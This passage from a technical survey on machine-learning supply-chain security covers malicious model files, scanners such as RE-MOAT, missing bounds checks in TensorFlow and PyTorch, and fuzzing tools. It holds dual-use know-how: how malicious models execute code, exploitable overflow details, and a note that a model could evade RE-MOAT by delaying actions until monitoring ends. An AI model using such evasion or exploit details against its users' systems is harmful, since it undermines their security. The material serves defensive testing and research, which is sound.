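| Skops, pickle fallback | yes | Unsafe |
| Keras with a Lambda layer that does nothing | no | Unsafe |
| Keras without a Lambda layer | no | Safe |

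None of the scanners supported the Skops format, although Hugging Face had introduced it as a secure way to share models. The label "Safe" therefore meant only that no scanner had reported a problem. One scanner also identified pickles by file name. It flagged a malicious pickle with the extension `.pkl`, but reported the same file as "not a pickle" when the extension was `.skops`.

These results make large counts of suspicious models hard to interpret. The 2025 study cites a report that the security company Protect AI had found unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models by April 2025. Protect AI's scanner flagged harmless Lambda layers, so an unknown share of those models were probably harmless. A separate count of 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months is better evidence that people publish such models.

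The researchers also surveyed people who use machine learning, without telling them the study was about security. Of 62 participants, 53 had loaded or shared models. They saw short Python programs that loaded a shared model with different settings, rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10, and selected any concerns they had.

| Setting | Average comfort | Worried that code might run |
|---|---|---|
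| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Some of the added comfort was justified, because both settings block simple attacks. But more than 90% of the participants from outside cybersecurity weren't concerned about code execution with safe mode on, even though a malicious model could still run code. The names of the settings may also have influenced people. Turning off either protection allows a file to run any code, yet far fewer participants worried about `weights_only=False`, which doesn't mention safety, than about turning off safe mode. The survey can't separate the effect of the name from other differences between the frameworks, and its 53 volunteers don't represent the whole field. Of those volunteers, 39 said they would feel more comfortable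 loading a model from a site with scanners.

### Watching what a model does to the machine

Most scanners check a file for known attacks. In 2026, Digregorio and colleagues presented RE-MOAT, which runs the model and observes its effects on the computer. A program must make a request to the operating system, known as a *system call*, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A model needs few system calls. Loading one from a local file, for example, doesn't require contacting a distant server.

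The researchers recorded the system calls of 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They checked each new kind of action by hand. For each framework, they wrote one list of permitted actions for loading and another for inference, each with 4 to 21 entries. RE-MOAT imports the framework first, so that the framework's start-up activity doesn't count, then tracks the model's system calls and reports any action that isn't on the list.

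RE-MOAT detected all 31 test attacks, which used eight published flaws, the Keras layer mentioned above and a method of misusing TensorFlow's own operators. The researchers had drawn up the lists without using any malicious models, so the result is good evidence that the tool can recognise attacks it hasn't seen before.

They then loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face, leaving out another 10,815 that needed software the test system lacked. RE-MOAT flagged 23 files, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. They didn't inspect the files that passed, so the test shows that false alarms are rare but not how many attacks the tool missed. They also tested only loading, which wouldn't reveal an attack that runs only when the model computes an answer.

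For comparison with other tools, the researchers used 334 pickle models that an earlier team had labelled. The table uses those labels, with one error corrected.

| Tool | Harmless models flagged or refused, of 254 | Malicious models missed, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-MOAT | 0 | 21 |
| ModelTracer, which watches for a fixed set of suspicious actions | 1 | 38 |
| ModelScan, which searches files for known dangers | 16 | 7 |
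| PickleBall, which permits only the operations a library's models need | 52 | 0 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 96 | 0 |

The paper's main result is that RE-MOAT missed nothing, but this depends on the researchers relabelling the 21 models it missed as harmless because none damaged the computer in the test. Eighteen only printed a message or did something similar. One of the other three tried to run a script that was missing from the collection, and could have been harmful if the script had been present. The relabelling is reasonable for a tool meant to detect damage, but an operator would probably still want to reject a file that runs unexpected code. The 96 refusals by PyTorch's restricted mode aren't really errors, since the mode isn't designed to load complete models.

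RE-MOAT can't catch a model that detects the monitoring and delays its malicious actions until the monitoring ends. Digregorio and colleagues know of no published model that does this, but attackers have had little reason to try so far. The tool also can't detect a program reading its own memory, which requires no system call, so it would have missed the out-of-bounds read in Ollama. Monitoring added at most a few seconds per model on a laptop. RE-MOAT reports a model's actions after they happen and doesn't block them, so it has to run on an isolated machine.

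### A loading procedure

No single precaution covers all of these attacks, so an operator should combine several:

1. Get the model from its original publisher and check the account name. Popularity is a poor substitute. Pluto Security cites a malicious Hugging Face repository that reached the top of the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Checking the publisher doesn't help if someone has taken over the account.
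2. Pin the model to an exact version, so that later changes by the publisher don't arrive unnoticed. A pinned version may already be malicious, and pinning doesn't cover other repositories that the configuration names. The loading library needs regular upgrades, because an old version keeps its old flaws.
3. Choose a data-only format such as safetensors, and take the model's code from a maintained library. This stops pickle attacks, but not a malicious configuration, a flaw in the loader or weights that an attacker has trained to misbehave.
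4. Scan every file, including the configuration. A model from the internet has no good reason to set `_attn_implementation_internal`. A clean result means little unless the scanner supports the format, and even then it may miss a new attack.
5. Download the files first, then load them in an isolated process without passwords, network access or permission to change other files. Malicious code can still run there, exhaust the machine's resources or exploit a flaw in the isolation.

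With Transformers, the second and third steps look like this:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "publisher/model",
    revision=COMMIT,            # the full identifier of one version
    use_safetensors=True,       # refuse pickle weights
    trust_remote_code=False,
)
```

If a model exists only as a pickle, the operator can load it in an isolated process, save its weights as safetensors and copy only that file out, so the production system never opens the pickle. Conversion can't remove a backdoor from the weights, so the model still needs testing before anyone relies on its answers.

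Isolation is harder for a running service, because the process has to receive users' data and return answers. A malicious model could read one customer's requests and hide them in its replies to another. A service that accepts models from customers should therefore give each customer a separate process that can access only that customer's data.

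## Why fast numerical code leaves out security checks

Several of the flaws described so far result from one missing comparison. Developers left out some of these checks to keep numerical code fast, which is the common explanation. Other checks are missing because developers of one layer relied on checks in another, because existing programs depended on old behaviour, or because nobody expected hostile input.

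### How much a check costs

How much a check slows the code depends mainly on how often it runs. Before adding two tensors of a million numbers each, an operator needs one comparison to confirm that they are the same size. The loop counter then keeps every position within bounds. Other operators take positions from the data. A *gather* operator, for example, receives a table and a list of row numbers and copies those rows, so it has to check every row number.

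| Operation | Checks needed | Numbers processed |
|---|---|---|
| Add two tensors of 1,000,000 numbers | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Gather 1,000 rows of 4,096 numbers | 1,000 | 4,096,000 |
| Gather 1,000,000 single numbers | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The checks in the first two cases are a tiny part of the work. In the third, every number needs its own comparison, which may slow the code noticeably. These counts don't measure running time. A processor often spends much of a gather waiting for memory, which can hide the time the comparison takes, but a check inside a loop can stop the compiler from processing several numbers with one instruction.

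Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Go insert bounds checks automatically, and their compilers remove a check when they can prove the index is valid. A simple loop over a tensor may therefore keep few checks or none. When the indices come from the data, the checks usually remain unless the programmer bypasses them, as Ollama's developers did with `unsafe.Slice`.

### Checks that disappear from the released program

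C++ developers often compile the same program in two ways. A *debug build* contains checks that stop the program when one of the developers' assumptions is false. A *release build*, which users install, leaves those checks out so that it runs faster.

TensorFlow Lite, the edition of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices, relied on a debug check when it worked out the size that two tensors had in common. In simplified form, the code did this:

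```cpp
int common_size(int first, int second) {
    DCHECK_EQ(first, second);  // does nothing in a release build
    return first;
}
```

OSV's *GHSA-mxjj-953w-2c2v* (2020) describes the result, CVE-2020-15208. In a release build, the function returned the first tensor's size without comparing it with the second's. If the first tensor held 1,000 numbers and the second held 10, an operator that combined them could continue for 990 numbers past the end of the second, reading or writing out of bounds depending on how it used that tensor.

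A team at Qihoo 360, the company behind one of the 2017 surveys, reported the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2020-15208* gives a publication date of 25 September 2020 and lists fixes for five release series, from version 1.15.4 to version 2.3.1. OSV gives the flaw a severity score of 7.4 under CVSS 3.1, where the attack is rated difficult, and 8.6 under CVSS 4.0, where it is rated easy. Neither score includes any harm to availability, although an out-of-bounds access can easily crash a program.

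Speed is a weak reason for leaving out this check, since multiplying two 512 × 512 matrices takes about 134 million multiplications and checking their sizes takes one comparison. The function could even have kept the program within bounds without reporting an error, by returning the smaller of the two sizes. Habit is a more likely reason, because developers use debug checks for mistakes they expect to find in testing. Here, though, an attacker could cause the same mismatch after release.

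Some code still left out overflow checks after the fix. In a later copy of TensorFlow Lite's file of shared functions (TensorFlow, 2017), one function counts a tensor's elements by multiplying its dimensions. Only debug builds stop if the result is too large for a signed 32-bit number. According to a comment in the file, most of TensorFlow Lite converts the count to 32 bits without checking that it fits. For a tensor of 65,536 × 65,536 elements, a release build returns the correct count, but code that copies it into 32 bits gets zero, as in the earlier decoder example. The check takes only one division per dimension, or four for a typical batch of images. An attacker may still be unable to exploit the overflow, because other code may reject such a tensor first.

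The same file shows how seriously the developers take speed. Many of its functions are *inline*, so the compiler can copy their instructions into each place that uses them and avoid the time a call takes. According to a comment, developers may change this only if MobileNet and MobileBERT, two small models for phones, run as fast as before. In comments above six functions, the developers tell programmers to check for an empty result themselves. Most of these functions also have a more careful version that returns an explicit success or failure. The developers recommend it when the program is too large, apparently because it takes less space.

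### Native code that relies on Python's checks

Most people call an operator through a Python function, which can check the arguments before passing them on. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the native code underneath, which developers optimise for speed, may assume that these checks have already happened. When someone reaches the native code by another route, they have not.

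TensorFlow's `tf.raw_ops` lets a Python program call native operators directly, skipping any checks in the functions that usually wrap them. A saved model also bypasses those functions, because it contains a graph of operators that TensorFlow's native code runs directly. Whoever made the file can choose many of the operators' arguments. `QuantizedResizeBilinear`, which read beyond its memory when given empty tensors, therefore needed its check in the native code.

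Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem using PyTorch's EmbeddingBag, which adds or averages groups of rows from a table. It takes a list of row numbers and a list of offsets that mark where each group starts. With row numbers 4, 7, 2, 9 and 1 and offsets 0 and 3, the first group is rows 4, 7 and 2, and the second is rows 9 and 1. PyTorch's rules require the offsets to be one-dimensional when the row numbers are one-dimensional. The C++ code didn't enforce this, so it could calculate positions from offsets with an invalid shape.

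Two existing analysis tools missed the bug because one analyzes only Python and the other only C and C++, and each layer looked reasonable by itself. Yang and colleagues built a tool that follows tensors from one language to the next, and found 31 new bugs in PyTorch's code for Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 of them. This is good evidence that such mismatches still occur in a mature library, but some of the bugs may not be vulnerabilities, and a targeted search can't show what share of operators has such bugs.

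Speed explains little of this, since checking the number of dimensions takes one comparison per call. A check in the native code also protects every route into it. The underlying problem is that developers of each layer can believe the other layer is responsible for the check. Inside a library, it is often sensible for one function to rely on another's checks. For example, a helper function in TensorFlow Lite assumes that its index is within bounds, and a comment documents this. Repeating the check there would be wasteful if every caller had already done it, but a developer who adds a new caller has to notice the comment.

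### One operator with many versions

A library may need a separate version of each operator for every combination of processor and number type. Three kinds of processor and eight number types make 24 versions. C++ can generate the versions for different number types from one piece of code, so a single check may cover all of them. But the versions for different processors are often written separately, so a developer can add a check to one and miss another.

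Documentation for three libraries shows how much the results can differ when a program requests an item that doesn't exist. The table draws on TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.GatherNd* and *tf.raw_ops.Gather*, the entry for the latter operation in Huawei's MindSpore framework, and JAX's *The Sharp Bits*.

| Operation | On a CPU | On a GPU or other accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow GatherNd, default | error | ignores the bad index |
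| TensorFlow Gather | error | unspecified result, described as safe |
| MindSpore gather | error | error on a GPU, possibly undefined on Huawei's Ascend chips |
| JAX array read | nearest valid item | nearest valid item |

A developer who tests a TensorFlow program on a CPU and then runs it on a GPU can therefore lose an error message without changing any code. According to the GatherNd page, the difference is historical, and TensorFlow keeps it for backward compatibility. For example, a program that uses −1 to mean "no entry" works on a GPU because TensorFlow ignores that index, and it would fail if TensorFlow began to report an error. Programmers can now choose the behaviour with a setting, but GPUs don't support the option that raises an error. The option that ignores bad indices works on both processors and puts a zero in the result.

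A missing error message doesn't always mean that the program accessed memory out of bounds. TensorFlow describes Gather's result on a GPU as safe, so the risk there is a wrong answer. MindSpore's warning about Ascend gives less assurance, so a cautious developer should check the indices before calling the operator.

### Wrong numbers instead of crashes

Errors are harder to report from GPU code. A GPU runs thousands of calculations at once, while the CPU usually continues with other work. To find out whether one calculation failed, the CPU has to wait for the GPU and read back a result. According to JAX's documentation, raising an error from code on an accelerator "can be difficult or impossible".

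JAX instead defines what happens when an index is out of range. A program that reads position 11 of an array holding the numbers 0 to 9 gets 9, the last value. JAX skips writes to such positions. It still has to compare the index with the array's size, so it does the work of detecting the error but doesn't report it. A programmer can have these reads return a special "not a number" value instead, which makes the mistake visible in the output.

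JAX's handling of out-of-bounds indices prevents a memory error, but the answer may still be wrong. During training, computing gradients turns reads into writes and writes into reads, and JAX handles a bad index differently in each. Its documentation therefore suggests treating the result of an out-of-bounds index as undefined.

Without a bounds check, a GPU operator can silently alter other data. PyTorch reserves GPU memory in large blocks and divides them among tensors. Suppose one tensor holds 1,000 four-byte numbers, and another begins 4,096 bytes after the start of the first. If an operator writes to position 1,100 of the first tensor, it reaches byte 4,400 and changes the number at position 76 of the second. That memory belongs to the program, so the hardware usually reports no error.

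PyTorch's GPU operators contain *asserts*, checks that stop the operator when a condition is false, but at one time release builds left most of them out. In *restore proper cuda assert behavior with DNDEBUG*, a change to PyTorch, Gimelshein noted that invalid reads and writes had become silent errors in most cases. Gimelshein restored the asserts in release builds for Nvidia GPUs, arguing that all of them prevented illegal memory access and "should never be disabled". Gimelshein gave no measurements, but the change shows that the developers of a library where speed matters greatly accepted any slowdown from the checks.

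On AMD GPUs, the same asserts had a different history:

1. A release build for AMD failed to compile because two declarations of the assert function conflicted. PyTorch's *fix __assert_fail() declaration mismatch error* records that the developers solved this by switching the asserts off. The automated tests for AMD hadn't revealed the conflict, because they didn't use the release setting that triggered it.
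2. PyTorch's *Fixes the kernel asserts API declaration mismatch error* removed the conflict, but the developers continued to skip a test of the asserts because of their effect on performance.
3. PyTorch's *Introduce TORCH_DISABLE_GPU_ASSERTS* added a build setting that left the asserts on for Nvidia and off for AMD by default.

PyTorch's developers first switched off the asserts on AMD to solve a compatibility problem. The documentation now gives performance as the reason, but doesn't include a measure of how much the asserts slow the code. Speed may still be a good reason to keep them off.

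Even when asserts are on, they catch only the mistakes a developer anticipated. Nvidia's compute-sanitizer instead monitors a running GPU program's memory accesses. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used it to find seven memory access violations in PyTorch and TensorFlow, five of which produced no visible error. Testing averaged about 3.6 tests per second with the checker on, which is fast enough for that purpose. The paper doesn't report how much the checker slowed each operator, so we can't tell from these results whether it would be fast enough for a production service.

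### Code written for researchers' own data

Researchers who process their own pictures have little reason to expect a malicious file. If a damaged picture crashes the program, they delete the picture and start again. The same code becomes dangerous when someone puts it behind a website that accepts uploads.

This explanation fits much of what the 2017 surveys found, including OpenCV's BMP reader, which used the number of colours given in a file without checking it. Lohn wrote in 2020 that filtering inputs for security was still relatively new in machine learning, although it was standard elsewhere. Web developers, for instance, had long removed database commands that attackers typed into forms.

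However, the evidence for this cause is circumstantial, because an advisory usually describes the missing check and not what the programmer expected when writing the code. Code comments occasionally give a hint. In Eigen, a C++ library that TensorFlow uses for arithmetic, a function that accepts a list of tensor sizes contains the note "todo: add assertion", so someone evidently knew the check was missing and postponed it. This is only one example, and the note doesn't show that the code is vulnerable.

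### The maintainers' reasons and the critics' replies

Maintainers can argue that trusting the input was a reasonable choice. A numerical library does calculations for another program, whose developer knows where the data comes from. Checking an image once, when it arrives, is more efficient than checking its tensor in each of a hundred layers. If the developer also trusts the model, an outsider may have no way to choose an operator's arguments. And if the model is malicious, its author may be able to run code anyway, which is why Google's security team compared loading an untrusted model to running untrusted code. Several projects' security policies take a similar position.

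Critics reply that even careful developers can easily cross this line by accident. A photo service that lets users choose an output size passes that number to the resizer. A trusted model can also calculate a bad index from a hostile input. TensorFlow's response supports the critics, since its developers treated CVE-2020-15208 as a vulnerability and patched five release series.

The second argument is about fairness: a check in an inner loop slows the program for everyone, though most users never process a hostile file. A 1% slowdown in a job that uses 10,000 GPUs wastes the equivalent of 100 of them, and on a phone it drains the battery. This argument is strong when each number needs its own check, or when the CPU has to wait for the GPU to report an error. It is much weaker for the size comparisons missing from TensorFlow Lite and EmbeddingBag, which would run only once per call.

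Critics also point out that honest users benefit from checks. A researcher whose operator silently overwrites another tensor may publish a wrong result or spend days looking for the cause. If a check slows the code a lot, a library can turn it on by default and let people who trust their data turn it off. PyTorch leaves its asserts off by default on AMD GPUs, and anyone who wants them has to compile the library from source, which most users probably won't do.

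Compatibility is sometimes a better reason than speed to leave out a protection. Changing a resizer's default, for example, can make existing models slightly less accurate. Maintainers can't retrain everyone's models, but they can add a safe option, warn people who use the old behaviour, and change the default in a major release. New operators have no existing users, so compatibility is no reason to release them without checks.

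Maintainers also have limited time. Each check needs an error message, a test and a review, perhaps for several processors. This affects volunteers most, so it explains less about TensorFlow and PyTorch, which large companies help to develop. PyTorch's maintainers merged 20 of the patches that Yang and colleagues submitted. That suggests they were willing to accept fixes when somebody else did the work, although it doesn't show how many of those patches added a check or how each one affected run time.

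Incentives probably matter too, but the evidence is thin. Anyone who runs a benchmark can see that a new release is slower, while a missing check may go unnoticed for years. TensorFlow Lite's rule about MobileNet and MobileBERT protects speed with a specific test. The comment that sets this rule doesn't require tests of invalid inputs, though other parts of the project may.

### Turning on the missing checks during testing

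A team that depends on such a library can recover some of the missing checks before release, when speed matters less:

- Run the test suite on a CPU as well as a GPU, because some TensorFlow operators report bad indices only on a CPU.
- Test native code in a debug build. TensorFlow Lite would then stop at a tensor whose element count doesn't fit in 32 bits.
- Run GPU tests with compute-sanitizer on Nvidia hardware.
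- On AMD hardware, compile PyTorch with `-DROCM_FORCE_ENABLE_GPU_ASSERTS:BOOL=ON`.
- Call custom operators directly, without the Python function that normally checks their arguments.

If a mismatch stops the debug build during testing, developers may conclude that the code handles it, although the release build will carry on. They should run the same invalid inputs through the release build and confirm that each one produces an ordinary error.

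## Searching a library for unknown flaws

A team that depends on a library can also search it for flaws that nobody has reported. Debug builds and memory checkers reveal a fault only when an input triggers it, so much of the work lies in producing the right inputs. The search has six steps:

1. Choose a target. Code that handles outsiders' data comes first, such as image decoders and resizers, followed by native operators with many options.
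2. Find out which inputs the target accepts.
3. Generate many inputs, especially near the limits of what it accepts.
4. Run them and look for misbehaviour, including errors that don't stop the program.
5. Reduce each failing input to the smallest one that still fails.
6. Decide whether an attacker could supply such an input.

### Learning what an operator accepts

The simplest fuzzers generate random bytes, which a library usually rejects before running much of its code. A PNG file, for example, must begin with eight fixed bytes, which random data would match about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ attempts. Fuzzers for image decoders therefore usually start from valid files and alter them, as the Maryland team did with a portrait. Many also record which lines of code each file reaches, and keep altering the files that reach new lines.

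Operators are harder to test because their arguments have to fit together. Suppose an operator requires two four-dimensional tensors of the same shape. If a fuzzer picks each dimension at random from 1 to 100, the odds that the shapes match are one in 100 million. If the tensors must also have the same number type, chosen at random from eight, the odds fall to one in 800 million. The argument checks reject all the other calls before they reach the code that reads and writes the tensors' memory.

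Researchers have tried several ways to learn the rules. *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that FreeFuzz (2022) ran open-source programs and recorded the types of the arguments they passed. DocTer (2022) extracted rules from the libraries' documentation. IvySyn (2023) tested native operators directly, bypassing the Python checks, and then built Python programs that reproduced the crashes. TitanFuzz (2023) had language models write the test programs because the models had already learned many of the rules from published code.

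Each source of rules has gaps. Existing programs mostly contain common calls, documentation can be incomplete, and language models favour popular operators. Centaur, the tool in *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026), uses a language model to propose rules and checks them against valid inputs. A constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of conditions, then generates new inputs from the rules that pass. A false rule can still pass if the valid inputs are too similar. For instance, if they all had even widths, Centaur could accept a rule that widths must be even and never test an odd one.

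### Boundary values for a pooling operator

Max pooling shrinks a tensor by moving a window across it and keeping the largest number at each position. For an input H rows high, a window K rows high, a step of S rows and P rows of padding at each edge, the output height is

output height = ⌊(H + 2P − K) / S⌋ + 1

The brackets mean rounding down. With H = 128, P = 1, K = 5 and S = 1, the output has 126 rows. PyTorch also limits the padding to half the window's height.

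Mistakes are most likely where a rule changes from true to false, so a tester chooses values on both sides of each limit:

| Case | H | K | S | P | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window just fits | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 row |
| Window one row too high | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | error |
| Padding makes the window fit | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 row |
| Step far longer than the input | 10 | 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 row |
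| Step of zero | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | error |
| Empty input | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | error |

The following program combines such values and compares PyTorch's results on a CPU and an Nvidia GPU:

```python
from itertools import product
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

def run(x, k, s, p):
    try:
        return F.max_pool2d(x, k, s, p).cpu()
    except RuntimeError:
        return None

heights, windows = [0, 1, 2, 31, 32, 33], [0, 1, 2, 3, 33]
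steps, paddings = [0, 1, 2, 1000], [0, 1, 16]

for h, k, s, p in product(heights, windows, steps, paddings):
    x = torch.rand(1, 1, h, h)
    a, b = run(x, k, s, p), run(x.cuda(), k, s, p)
    if (a is None) != (b is None):
        print("only one failed:", h, k, s, p)
    elif a is not None and not torch.equal(a, b):
        print("different results:", h, k, s, p)
```

Under the rules above, 93 of the 360 combinations are valid, and the other 267 should produce an error. Max pooling only copies numbers, so the two processors should give identical results.

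Integer overflows require larger tensors. The smallest square tensor whose element count exceeds the signed 32-bit limit of 2,147,483,647 is 46,341 × 46,341, since 46,340 × 46,340 falls just below it. At four bytes per element, a tensor of either size takes about 8.6 GB of memory, and an output of the same size takes another 8.6 GB.

A small input can trigger a memory error in operators that let the caller choose the output size. Li and colleagues did this with PyTorch's adaptive average pooling by requesting an output of 40 channels of 1 × 67,108,607 from a 40 × 40 × 40 tensor. The output would hold about 2.7 billion numbers, exceeding the signed 32-bit limit. The researchers blame faulty boundary checks in the GPU code but don't say whether an integer overflowed.

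A tester can test a resizer the same way, using output sizes of zero, one, the input size, one pixel more or less than the input size, and a width and height whose product exceeds the limit.

### Detecting crashes, bad memory accesses and disagreements

A crash is the easiest failure to detect, but a program often keeps running after a memory error. Memory checkers catch many of the errors that don't cause crashes. For C and C++ code, AddressSanitizer, an option in common compilers, places forbidden zones around each piece of reserved memory and stops the program if it accesses one of them. Compute-sanitizer does a similar job on Nvidia GPUs. When using it on PyTorch, testers should set `PYTORCH_NO_CUDA_MEMORY_CACHING=1` to turn off memory caching, so that a write from one tensor into the next doesn't look legitimate.

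*Differential testing* finds wrong answers by running the same calculation in two ways that should give the same result. The pooling program compares the results from two processors. Another approach compares the results from PyTorch's *eager* mode, which runs operators one at a time, with those from its *compiled* mode, which may merge several operators to save time.

Exact agreement is too strict for most calculations, because floating-point rounding depends on the order of the additions. FUEL, a fuzzer from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *May the Feedback Be with You!*, accepts two results a and b if

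|a − b| ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 × |b|

FUEL also reports a possible bug if one mode raises an error and the other doesn't. If both do, it treats the test as invalid.

FUEL found CVE-2025-46148 this way. Its test padded a tensor, flattened it, split it into halves and subtracted one half from the other. One number in the result was −1.7754 in eager mode and −2.3608 in compiled mode, a difference about 170 times the tolerance. The compiler had merged the operators assuming that a certain value was always positive, but it could be zero. PyTorch's developers gave the bug their highest priority and quickly fixed it.

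Differential testing can't detect a mistake that both sides of the comparison share. Its results also depend on how large a difference it tolerates. PyTorch's developers rejected five of FUEL's reports because the differences were too small to matter, and suggested a higher tolerance.

### Reducing a failure and judging who could cause it

A generated test may contain dozens of operators when two are enough to cause the failure. To reduce it, the tester removes an operator or shrinks a dimension, runs the test again and keeps the change if the same failure remains. The tester can replace random values with zeros in the same way. The final version should record the library version and hardware, since the library may run different code on another processor.

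Reduction also reveals duplicates, because many long tests can shrink to the same short one. Starting with small tests saves time too. Zou, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements*, divided the models generated by two existing tools into a slower and a faster half. For one tool, testing with the faster models took 110 seconds per bug, compared with 794 for the slower ones. For the other, it took 994 and 1,195 seconds. The slower models still revealed slightly more bugs in total, so it makes sense to run small tests first without abandoning large ones.

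The tester then has to work out who controls each argument. As with TensorFlow's resizing flaws, an ordinary upload normally can't trigger the adaptive pooling error, but a customer's model could.

FUEL also found CVE-2025-55559, in which TensorFlow's eager mode accepted a model with a convolution layer, but compiled mode stopped with an error about a negative dimension. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.5, and Yang and colleagues say it can cause denial of service. Their example depends on the model's shapes and padding setting, which users of an ordinary image classifier don't control, so an attacker would probably need to supply the model or choose its settings.

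### Two recent fuzzers

GPU-Fuzz and FUEL look for different failures. For GPU-Fuzz, Li and colleagues focused on the arguments of single operators. Two of them spent about a month extracting 45 rules for 13 types of operator from the documentation. A constraint solver finds values that satisfy the rules, and GPU-Fuzz runs the resulting call under compute-sanitizer in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Baidu's PaddlePaddle.

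Without extra constraints, a solver tends to return similar solutions, often the smallest permitted values. After each test, GPU-Fuzz therefore picks one argument at random, excludes that argument's current value and runs the solver again. It also excludes values with the same hash as the current one, which moves new solutions further from the values already tested.

The search found 13 new bugs: seven in PyTorch, two in TensorFlow and four in PaddlePaddle. At the time of the paper, maintainers had fixed one and confirmed 11 others. The paper lists five of the 13 as silent memory errors, although Li and colleagues conclude that most were. Another was an invalid read that may cause a crash later, and the rest produced errors or failed assertions.

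One of the PyTorch bugs involved a transposed convolution, an operator that enlarges a tensor. A step of 200, which PyTorch allows, made the number of elements too large for 32 bits. The code calculated the number correctly in 64 bits, then copied it into a 32-bit variable and used the truncated number to divide the work among the GPU's threads. As a result, some threads wrote outside the reserved memory. Someone writing tests by hand would be unlikely to try a step of 200.

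Li and colleagues also compared GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith, an earlier tool that builds whole models. They ran each five times on PyTorch, for four hours at a time. The table gives averages per run:

| | NNSmith | GPU-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 19,063 | 51,860 |
| Memory errors | 0 | 26 |
| Configuration errors | 0 | 80 |
| Disagreements between results | 293 | 0 |
| Exceptions | 3 | 0 |

The two tools evidently complement each other. But the paper doesn't say whether NNSmith's tests also ran under compute-sanitizer. If they didn't, silent memory errors would have gone unnoticed, and NNSmith's count of zero would partly reflect the missing checker. The 106 failures per run can't all be distinct new bugs, since the whole project found only 13.

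FUEL tests combinations of operators using two language models. One writes a test, and the other summarises which new code a successful test reached, what a failure looked like, or why a test was invalid, then suggests what to try next. For example, when FUEL found a bug in a two-dimensional pooling operator, the second model suggested testing the three-dimensional version, which had the same problem. Because language models keep choosing common operators, a separate search procedure favours those that FUEL has rarely used.

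Yang and colleagues ran FUEL and four other tools on PyTorch for 24 hours each:

| Tool | Tests | Valid tests | Lines of code reached | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUEL | 3,587 | 78% | 97,195 | 8 |
| NeuRI | 632,310 | 93% | 92,274 | 2 |
| WhiteFox | 7,651 | 52% | 88,390 | 1 |
| NNSmith | 103,248 | 100% | 87,922 | 1 |
| TitanFuzz | 40,721 | 90% | 98,487 | 0 |

TitanFuzz reached the most code but found no bugs, so coverage is a poor measure of how well a tool finds bugs. The coverage figures come from a tool for Python code, so they don't show how much of the C++ and GPU code the tests reached. The comparison also favors FUEL, because all five tools had to find differences between eager and compiled mode. These differences often come from merging several operators, and TitanFuzz tests operators one at a time.

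In total, Yang and colleagues reported 104 bugs. Developers confirmed 93 and fixed 53. All the fixed bugs were in PyTorch, and 14 of the reported bugs received CVE identifiers. Language-model fees for the experiments were $40.89, or about 39 cents per reported bug, excluding GPUs and the time people spent checking reports. Pairing Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5 increased the number of bugs found in 1,000 tests from six to eight but raised the cost from $1.68 to $9.63.

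### Searching the source code without running it

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it needs neither an input that triggers the flaw nor the hardware on which it occurs. Phoenix, the 2026 tool that found the EmbeddingBag bug, works this way. Yang and colleagues gave it 40 past PyTorch fixes and 16 general descriptions of security weaknesses. For each, a language model summarises the underlying mistake and names a function where a similar one might occur. Phoenix retrieves that function's code, and the model lists what the code assumes about each tensor as the tensor passes from one programming language to another. Phoenix then looks for assumptions that no earlier code guarantees.

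| Tool | Alarms | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 36 | 31 |
| Bandit, for Python | 172 | 1 |
| Clang Static Analyzer, for C and C++ | 218 | 0 |

The retrieved code was essential. Without it, the model invented code that didn't exist, and 26 of 43 alarms were false.

One of the 31 bugs was in code for training with three-dimensional average pooling. To find the start of each sample in a batch, the code multiplied height, width and channels but left out depth. With a depth of 8, it would have moved an eighth of the correct distance and read the wrong sample's data, probably without crashing.

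Another flaw was a pair of missing parentheses in code that lets several GPUs share memory. The number of available channels should be the memory size divided by the product of four bytes and the number of GPUs. With 2,048 bytes and eight GPUs, this gives 2,048 / (4 × 8) = 64. The code instead calculated 2,048 / 4 × 8 = 4,096, so its check accepted channel numbers far beyond the reserved memory. A fuzzer would have needed several connected GPUs to trigger the flaw.

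Yang and colleagues also ran two fuzzers, TitanFuzz and WhiteFox, which together found 20 bugs. Phoenix found only one of these, so a team with enough time has reason to run both Phoenix and the fuzzers. TitanFuzz found 12 of the 20, although it had found none in FUEL's 24-hour test. Its newer language model, GPT-5.4, may explain some of the improvement, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

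### AI agents as bug finders in 2026

An agent can read code, write a test, run it and examine the result. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) concludes that agents work best with a structured, multi-step procedure, and that simply asking them to find vulnerabilities in a program is less effective. The paper covers targets such as firmware, Windows drivers and web applications.

Phoenix provides a well-documented case involving machine-learning libraries, but the most publicised case concerns FFmpeg. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model had found, among other things, a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's H.264 decoder.

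The decoder keeps a table of slices, the sections of a video frame, and reserves one value as a marker. An ordinary entry could take the same value, and the decoder then failed to distinguish the two. The researcher tosanjay traced the flaw to code from 2003 that became exploitable after a change in 2010.

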